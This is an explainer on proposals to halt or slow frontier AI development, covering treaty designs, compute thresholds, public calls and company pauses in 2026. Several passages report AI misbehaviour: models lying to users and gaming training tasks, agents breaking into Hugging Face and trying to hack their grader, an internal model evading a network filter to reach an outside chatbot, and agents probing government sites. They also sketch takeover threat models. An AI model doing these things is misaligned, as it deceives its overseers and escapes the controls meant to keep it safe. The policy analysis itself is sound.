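# A long-term moratorium on frontier AI development: its design, its enforcement and the narrow AI it would permit

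## What a moratorium on frontier AI is, and the terms it depends on

A moratorium on frontier AI is a binding stop on the development of general-purpose AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. It lasts until the parties meet stated conditions or a fixed term ends, which could take years or decades. It would still allow work on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein shapes. No government has imposed such a moratorium. Its advocates want it mainly because they doubt that anyone could control superintelligence, an AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They also fear the misuse of powerful models and a war between states racing to build them. Opponents point to the gains in medicine, science and income that the world would forgo, and many doubt that a ban would hold.

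### How a frontier model is made

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems at or close to the state of the art. Which systems meet this definition changes as the field advances. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now an ordinary one. A ban therefore needs a fixed threshold, and most proposals try to base it on how developers make these models.

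Developing a frontier AI model begins with a large training run. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data while the model repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Engineers do not choose the weights by hand, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. Partly for this reason, regulators look to things they can count, such as the amount of computation used in training.

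In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. This turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant and can make it considerably more capable. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions, and a ban that covers only training would still allow it for every existing model. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but the total across millions of users is large. Models also often do better on hard problems when their operators let them compute for longer.

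Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes total training compute, the number of FLOP used to train a model, as a key determinant of what the model can do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation a second nonstop, they would need about sixteen million years to do that many.

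An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At half that speed, which is realistic, one H100 would take about 250 years to do the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, and a thousand would take about three months. Because chips differ in speed, proposals measure capacity in H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Frontier training therefore requires buildings full of expensive, specialised hardware that inspectors can look for.

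A model's capability depends on training methods and data as well as compute. As methods and data improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues give, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in two years. A compute ceiling, the amount of training compute above which a run is illegal, would therefore permit more capable models every year if it stayed fixed.

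Narrow AI is harder to define than the protein example suggests. A company can take a broad language model, tune it for chemistry and sell it as a chemistry tool, but the model will keep most of its broad ability. Narrow models can also be harmful, since one trained only on biological data might help someone design a pathogen.

### Pause, slowdown, licensing and moratorium

People who want to hold AI back often want different things. A pause stops work for a short, fixed time, usually months, and ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned by then. A slowdown lets development continue at a limited rate. A licensing regime lets a developer build or release a new system once a regulator has approved it. A moratorium bans a whole class of development for everyone it binds until its conditions are met or its term ends.

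The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" is a proposal for a slowdown. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were not calling for a pause, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went somewhat further in September. *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we must slow the pace", with outside evaluators inside the companies and agreed limits on the rate of progress.

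Real proposals combine licensing with a moratorium. Writing as president of the Future of Life Institute, a US advocacy group, Aguirre (2026) asked every country in *Statement* to require licensing both before AI systems are developed and before they are released. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The two policies are also hard to separate in practice, because a regulator who refuses every application has imposed a moratorium, and a moratorium with exemptions needs an office to grant them.

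A proposal's name is also a poor guide to whether it is a moratorium. In Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, stop frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long such agreements can last, calls the stop a pause, but five binding years with chip counts and data centre audits amount to a moratorium with a fixed term. Barnett and Scher would set no end date for their moratorium, which they call "the Halt". It would last as long as safety requires, potentially decades, and they plan separately for the short pause that would come before it.

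The length of a halt largely determines who must take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In the calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances, and a leader that has stopped produces no new advances to spread. On either figure, a country acting alone could pause only briefly before losing its lead, so a moratorium lasting decades has to bind its rivals as well.

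### The public calls, 2023 to 2026

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause was not meant to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The organisers wanted developers and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols.

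The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until there was wide agreement among scientists that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (The Nation Thailand, 2025) reported more than 800 signatories at the launch, and the institute later listed 134,015 signatures.

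Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent signatory of the statement: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Russell saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But a prohibition that ends when two conditions hold is, in form, a moratorium on one kind of system. The statement sets no limit short of superintelligence at which a developer must stop, so a company could keep training stronger models while denying that any of them was superintelligent. Hardin also reports a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety. The poll is some evidence of public sympathy, but it comes from a campaigning organisation and is little guide to support for the inspections and costs of an enforced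 ban.

Politicians took up the demand in 2026. In February the British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urged the United Kingdom to lead negotiations and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. In September, according to *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* in Common Dreams, the British MP Alex Sobel, US Senator Bernie Sanders and US Representative Greg Casar proposed bills to ban superintelligence. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that could disempower state authorities, rather than by the usual comparison with human ability. Later that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI, but did not call for a halt. The President of the Republic of Finland published the declaration as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

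The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026 from more than sixty organisations and experts, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda printed the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories want governments to declare an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, financing or selling frontier AI models, and to open talks on a binding international agreement. They also want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling such models at once, and investors to pause financing, disclose their exposure and press the companies they own to stop.

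The moratorium would stay in place until five conditions hold:

- independent bodies certify advanced models before release, against internationally agreed standards that include working containment and shutdown;
- companies disclose their spending on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks and failed tests;
- companies carry out human rights and environmental checks, backed by civil and criminal liability that extends to executives;
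- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment;
- strict controls govern AI in critical sectors, health and finance among them.

Read literally, the demand goes well beyond the 2023 letter, because it would also stop the deployment and sale of models that people already use. The signatories also define frontier AI differently, as advanced or autonomous models "that have the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". This definition depends on danger rather than generality, so it could cover a specialised biological model. They set no compute ceiling. Their conditions for ending the halt are mostly laws and institutions, which a determined group of governments could create in a few years, whereas the scientific consensus required by the 2025 statement might take decades or never come.

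### Five pressures on a long halt

A halt is stable if it prevents the development of banned systems for as long as it is meant to last. Over a few months, that depends largely on good faith and momentum, but a halt lasting decades has to withstand secret violations, open withdrawal, algorithmic progress, growth in computing power and changes of government.

A secret violation is when a party trains a banned model in a hidden or disguised facility. The key measure is breakout time, the time a party would need to reach a dangerous system after it starts to break the agreement. If the other parties can detect the attempt and respond within that time, the violator gains little. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that, between equally capable countries, the agreement holds only if a violator would need a lead of some minimum length before its advantage became decisive. If a lead of a few days were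 enough, even very good inspectors would be too late.

A state can also leave openly, by giving notice or simply by announcing that it no longer considers itself bound. Detection is then no problem, and the question is what the state gains by moving first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats this as a choice between staying in the agreement and restarting the race, and looks for the kind of agreement that least improves the first defector's chance of winning. A simple version of the comparison is that a state has reason to stay as long as

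Δp × V < Δq × L

where Δp is the rise in its chance of winning if it defects, V is what winning is worth to it, Δq is the rise in the probability of catastrophe, and L is what a catastrophe would cost it. Inspections and limits on chips can shrink Δp by making a large lead hard to build. They do nothing for Δq, which depends on how dangerous a government believes the race to be. A government that thinks the danger negligible will stay only if Δp is close to zero or if the other parties can punish it for leaving.

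Algorithmic progress weakens a halt even when everyone complies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) states that a cap on computing power would not pause AI development, even if the cap were below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would still increase capability. If factories also keep producing chips for permitted uses, the world's stock of computing power grows throughout the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* observes that a secret project then reaches the frozen frontier sooner, although the gap in capability is the same as before.

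The two effects multiply. Suppose a cheat can hide a constant share of the world's chips, and that this share would need ten years to train a banned model at the start of the halt. If methods improve threefold a year, as above, and the stock of chips doubles each year (a round number chosen for illustration), then after three years the same job is 6³, or 216, times faster and takes about seventeen days. Both rates are probably too high for a real moratorium, because the threefold figure reflects years in which researchers could experiment freely at large scale, and a treaty could limit chip production or research directly. But the calculation shows why a halt that consists only of a compute ceiling would not last long.

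Changes of government are the least technical of the five pressures, and Barnett and Scher list whether a halt could survive domestic political change among the open questions for research. Plan A would be signed in 2029 and last until a planned restart in 2040, so it would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. An election can suddenly change Δq in the inequality above, or at least the government's estimate of it. Governments already disagree widely. Aguirre notes that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week of September 2026 that the 22 countries called for human control of it.

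## The case for a halt lasting decades

People who call for a halt lasting decades think AI is far more dangerous than most governments do. Scher and colleagues set out the reasoning at length in the MIRI draft. They think humanity could probably survive most of the harms expected from AI, including mass unemployment, large cyberattacks and new biological weapons. They doubt that it could survive a superintelligence that pursued its own aims and permanently took power from people. Preventing that is the central task of alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

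### From unsolved alignment to a worldwide stop

The argument begins with the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers had not solved by late 2025. Users could still jailbreak leading models, tricking them into giving answers that their developers had tried to block. Models also lied to users and exploited flaws in their training tasks, scoring well without doing the job. Jailbreaks are the weaker evidence, because a determined user getting round a model's training is mainly a security problem. Lying and gaming a task come closer to the feared failure, since no user asks for them. In all these cases people could notice the fault and retrain the model, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

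No developer can predict before a training run exactly what the model will be able to do, so nobody can set a limit just short of the danger point. Stopping late would also make enforcement harder. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, inspectors have to control the computers that could run it as well as those that could train it. A model able to do AI research raises the same difficulty, because it could find more efficient training methods and so undo the limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033, and they think far stronger systems might follow within months or a few years.

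The halt has to be worldwide because a superintelligence built in one country would threaten people in all of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons anyway. The world has survived those four failures, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive one superintelligence. They therefore reject a deal that binds only the United States and China, because they expect it would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

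Some proponents of a long halt set no end date because nobody knows how long alignment will take. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher compared this approach with plans in which American companies race ahead of China and use their lead to work on safety. He thought such plans would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

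### The premises under dispute

The exact probability of catastrophe matters less to this argument than one might expect. Scher and colleagues use a figure of 10%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The answers are guesses about an unprecedented event, and most respondents evidently chose a lower number. But a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and even a 1% chance to 80 million.

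A risk of that size would justify large sacrifices, but not necessarily a halt. If licensing or slower development reduced the risk as much, either would be better. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that nothing milder would work, and people who share the fear disagree about that. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen want development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues counter that regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either, so they could not tell which systems deserved a licence.

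Other researchers dispute the speed. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that organisations predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment mostly still use simple statistical models that are decades old. A major reason is safety, since complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. If AI spreads that slowly, institutions have time to adapt and an abrupt stop looks unnecessary. But this evidence comes from cautious users, while Scher and colleagues worry about what happens inside AI companies. Some large technology firms said in 2025 that AI already wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Whether that leads to a runaway increase in capabilities is a separate dispute. The blogger starship006 (2024), who accepts some limits on AI, calls the danger of an accidental explosion in capabilities "fairly controversial".

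Societies usually manage a dangerous technology by building defences against it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because attacking with some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may continue to take fewer resources than defending against them. In other areas, such as computer security, defenders might win in the end, but attackers could have better tools for a while.

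Two other advocates rely less on the difficulty of alignment. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that many of the risks would remain even if developers solved alignment. A handful of companies or governments would hold enormous power, rival states might fight to prevent that, and machines would replace most people who work with their minds. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that even if a scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building superintelligence without using that method. On that reasoning, a technical discovery could not end the halt by itself, because governments would still have to make everyone use it. Miotti also thinks the chance to act is shrinking, because better algorithms and more efficient chips could, within a few years,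 make a project to build superintelligence too small for anyone to monitor.

### Why five years might be too short

Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they want a longer one because five years might still not be enough. They think unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would also need years of work, even if alignment turned out to be easy. World leaders could also end a long agreement early if they came to believe that a shorter halt was enough.

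An invented example shows what the extra years might buy. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if companies restart before anyone has solved alignment, and zero afterwards. Suppose also that the solution takes either 4 years, with a probability of 30%, or 25 years, with a probability of 70%. A five-year halt that holds leaves a risk of 7%, and a 25-year halt that holds leaves none. Now give each agreement a 3% chance of collapsing in any year. Its chance of lasting 4 years is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, and its chance of lasting 25 years is 0.97²⁵, or about 47%. The remaining risks are

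five-year halt: 10% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.89) ≈ 7.3%

25-year halt: 10% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.89 − 0.7 × 0.47) ≈ 4%

The long halt is still safer, but the chance of collapse removes more than half of its advantage. The example also assumes that alignment researchers make progress while frontier development is frozen.

A faster way out might be to have AI systems do the alignment research. This was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, and is a main focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. If machines could do decades of research in months, a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones that could solve it are more dangerous to build. People would also need to trust the results. For that, either the systems doing the research must already be aligned, or people must find a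 way to get useful work out of systems that are not. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. They object to relying on the plan, but allow that it might work if companies acted with much more caution than they do now.

They concede several costs of a halt, without putting figures on them in their list:

- the world would give up beneficial AI capabilities;
- the United States would lose its technological lead;
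- companies and financial markets would bear losses;
- inspections might leak sensitive information;
- officials could abuse their new powers, since they would track researchers, watch training runs and gather chips into central sites.

On the last point, Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse than a halt. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. But this comparison assumes that somebody solves alignment, which the rest of their case treats as unlikely to happen in time. If they are right about alignment, the alternative to an intrusive halt is probably extinction rather than a worse tyranny.

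### Who would govern under the MIRI draft

The draft gives most of the power to the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could later admit others. It sets policy, adopts the budget, and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits made when a party suspects a breach. Every new decision needs consensus, and existing arrangements stay in place without it.

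The Coalition Technical Body sits below the council and has divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and other tasks. The council appoints its Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and may recall them at any time. The body proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards as the field moves, but either council member can veto its decisions. The double veto also applies to individual projects, since an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve a medium-sized training run in writing before the developer starts it.

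In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training compute, on the size of unmonitored chip clusters, or on research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either government can block approval. This prevents an impatient government from loosening the limits alone, but it also lets one government block a lasting tightening. If researchers discovered a much more efficient training method, the Director-General could lower the compute ceiling the same day, but one government's objection would restore the old ceiling within a month.

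Other countries could join but would have no vote on the council. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would bind them as soon as the council's members agreed. Scher and colleagues say they modeled the council on the NPT's Board of Governors, by which they mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The resemblance is slight, because that board has 35 members and can decide by vote.

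*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains much the same rules as the MIRI draft but would govern them very differently. It would set up a world agency and a conference in which every member state had one vote. A fifteen-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, without their vetoes, and would take most decisions by majority. If the agency did not respond to a proposal for a medium-sized training run within thirty days, the run would be approved, unless the agency had asked for more time. Under the MIRI draft, the run would be blocked without a response. The council could tighten the rules over the objection of the United States or China, which would make it better at keeping up with new methods but would also make both countries unlikely to accept it.

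Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China claims as its territory, does not fit easily into either constitution. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the will to sign such an agreement. Their Appendix C therefore describes six stages by which they might come to it:

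1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips and to study methods of verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
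3. The two governments negotiate the ban and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment and on the social and political dangers of superintelligence.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommended plan. The stages have no dates, and no stage before the fourth limits how capable a new model may be. That fits poorly with their own argument that waiting spreads more chips around the world and brings dangerous models closer. In November 2025 they believed the full agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that later advances could weaken it. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, mentions events that might speed up the process, such as an alarming near miss or a surge of public support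 for regulation.

### Other designs for a long halt

Miotti drafted a ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), two years before the MIRI draft. He later founded ControlAI, whose 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases called Safety, Stability and Flourishing. Both proposals differ from the MIRI draft and Aguirre's essay in what they would forbid and who would be in charge.

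| Design | What it would ban | For how long | Who would govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above a compute ceiling, and research that leads towards superintelligence | No end date; potentially decades | A US–China council acting by consensus, with a technical body below it |
| Miotti | Building, owning or using AI above a compute ceiling, and all human-level AI | Until an agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely | A yearly conference of member states, and an agency still to be negotiated |
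| *A Narrow Path* | AI that improves other AI, can escape its environment, has no set bounds, or is superhuman at general tasks | At least 20 years | National authorities first, international institutions later |
| Aguirre | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | No fixed term | National law first, then an international agency |

Miotti's ban is the widest, because it covers the possession and use of AI systems by both civilians and armed forces. He would start the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does. Training GPT-4 took more than ten times that, by the estimate MIRI cites, so his treaty would have outlawed a product that millions of people were using in 2023. The MIRI draft would let them keep using it. Miotti's institutions are also the least complete. Member states would promise to negotiate an agency in good faith, so the treaty could come into force before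 any international inspectors existed. In the meantime, states would report their own hardware and meet once a year in Geneva.

ControlAI expects the first phase of *A Narrow Path* to prevent superintelligence for twenty years if governments carry it out properly, though the ban would not expire when those years end. Individual countries would pass the first-phase measures immediately, and a later phase would build the international institutions. If the United States acted first and alone, the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate would leave very little time for that later phase. The plan also bans AI that improves AI. Developers could let an assistant correct typing errors or write trivial functions, but could not give it a major role in research. starship006 doubts that anyone could draw this line. One engineer might consider a short program that searches for the best training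 settings trivial, while another might consider it a major contribution, and companies would have a strong incentive to choose the lenient reading.

ControlAI has since proposed narrower measures as well. One of its policy briefs calls for a national regulator to license any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the group has drafted bills for Britain and the United States, according to *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its campaign programme. Miotti still wants an outright ban. His Persuasion article asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement, but it gives no compute ceiling. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September not to wait for another warning shot.

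Aguirre would cap the computation used to train AI systems and also the computation used to run them, so that they could not operate too fast for people to supervise. The MIRI draft has no cap on running systems and lets owners keep running existing models in monitored buildings. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous systems, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. His design is the closest of the four to a permanent ban. He would let people build more powerful systems only after science and government had matured, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately chose to. The procedure in an appendix to the web edition of Keep the Future Human sets much weaker conditions. An agency that agrees the limits with member states could raise them once it judged this safe, for instance when developers could offer provable guarantees.

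## The case for slowing development under conditions

Many people who build frontier models fear what the models may become but would rather slow development than stop it. They expect that a far shorter delay than MIRI's, which could last decades, would remove much of the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Companies would keep training stronger models but take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

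### What a year or two might buy

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies must now slow down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI systems have been speeding up the work of building their successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On that estimate, an extra year would at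 least double the time available to prevent it.

Amodei's reasoning can also be used to argue for a halt. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment. If he is right, researchers could spend a halt of several years studying them without needing newer ones. To prefer pacing, one must also believe either that some problems appear only in stronger models or that the benefits of stronger models justify the added risk. Amodei does believe in the benefits, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

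Whether a year or two is enough depends on how hard alignment is. In the earlier invented example of a long halt, solving it takes either 4 years or 25. If dangerous systems are two years away at the present rate of development, halving that rate gives researchers four years, which is enough in the first case but far too little in the second. To get 25 years, developers would have to work at 8% of the present rate, which would feel like a halt to most of them. Pacing is therefore a good bet mainly for people who think a few more years of work would probably solve the problem.

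### The letter and the three steps

The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for less than Amodei's essay does. Its signatories want the tools for a slowdown only in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

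Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the companies would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A company in that position can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to slow down first.

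Amodei's plan tries to get round this by starting with something that one company can do alone:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. They check whether it follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
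3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. The second step needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. For instance, competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after the essay appeared, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The part that could start immediately was therefore the checking, which does not itself slow anyone down, even though supporters say that pacing can start now.

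Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law to go with the plan. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and that Amodei said it could get longer.

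Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, Anthropic would need 26 generations of models to gain one year. With a 90-day wait, it would need about four. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

### Advantages over a halt

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Pacing would let careful companies stay at the front, where he thinks they can raise standards across the industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he admits that a leading company also accelerates the field, and that a company can raise standards somewhat without leading. The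 blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

A slowdown would also need fewer inspectors, at least at first. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires tracking chips worldwide.

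The checks inside those few companies would be more intrusive, however, because an evaluator with an employee's access sees a company's most valuable methods, whereas someone can count chips without knowing what the company is computing. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The advantage would shrink further at the third step, when each government would want proof that companies in other countries were slowing down too.

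### A treaty with conditions

A company can ignore voluntary steps, so some supporters of a conditional slowdown want a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes one that would allow development above a compute threshold only under continuing audits. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it. An institute would test each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check how well the developer guards against theft and manages risk. The institute might also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.

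If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Several earlier proposals would exempt an international laboratory from their limits on development, but this treaty does not.

It is hard to say what should convince an institute. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per year, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Rewording a test question can change the result considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

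Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, notes that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. He therefore wants tests that would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe, although they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions.

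The treaty's effect depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Most development would continue if regulators had to prove that a model is dangerous, but if developers had to prove safety to a strict standard, every frontier model would probably fail and the treaty would in effect halt frontier development. The proposal is closer to the second rule, since the institutes must be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

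The treaty would also require considerable trust between rivals. Institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept one another's results. The United States might have to rely on a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese military model was safe, and vice versa. Each state would enforce pauses on its own developers, so a lenient institute could give its country an advantage. The proposal suggests that international inspections might reduce suspicion.

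Governments could build such a system gradually. In Belfield's version, companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they start. This avoids a sudden ban, but he expects that the full set of institutions, including international ones, may take years or decades to build, while Amodei's worst fears are for the next six to twelve months.

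### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, first after the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that it did no reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

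The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a weak network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, but an automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run only about two and a half hours after they began to review it. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed government websites.

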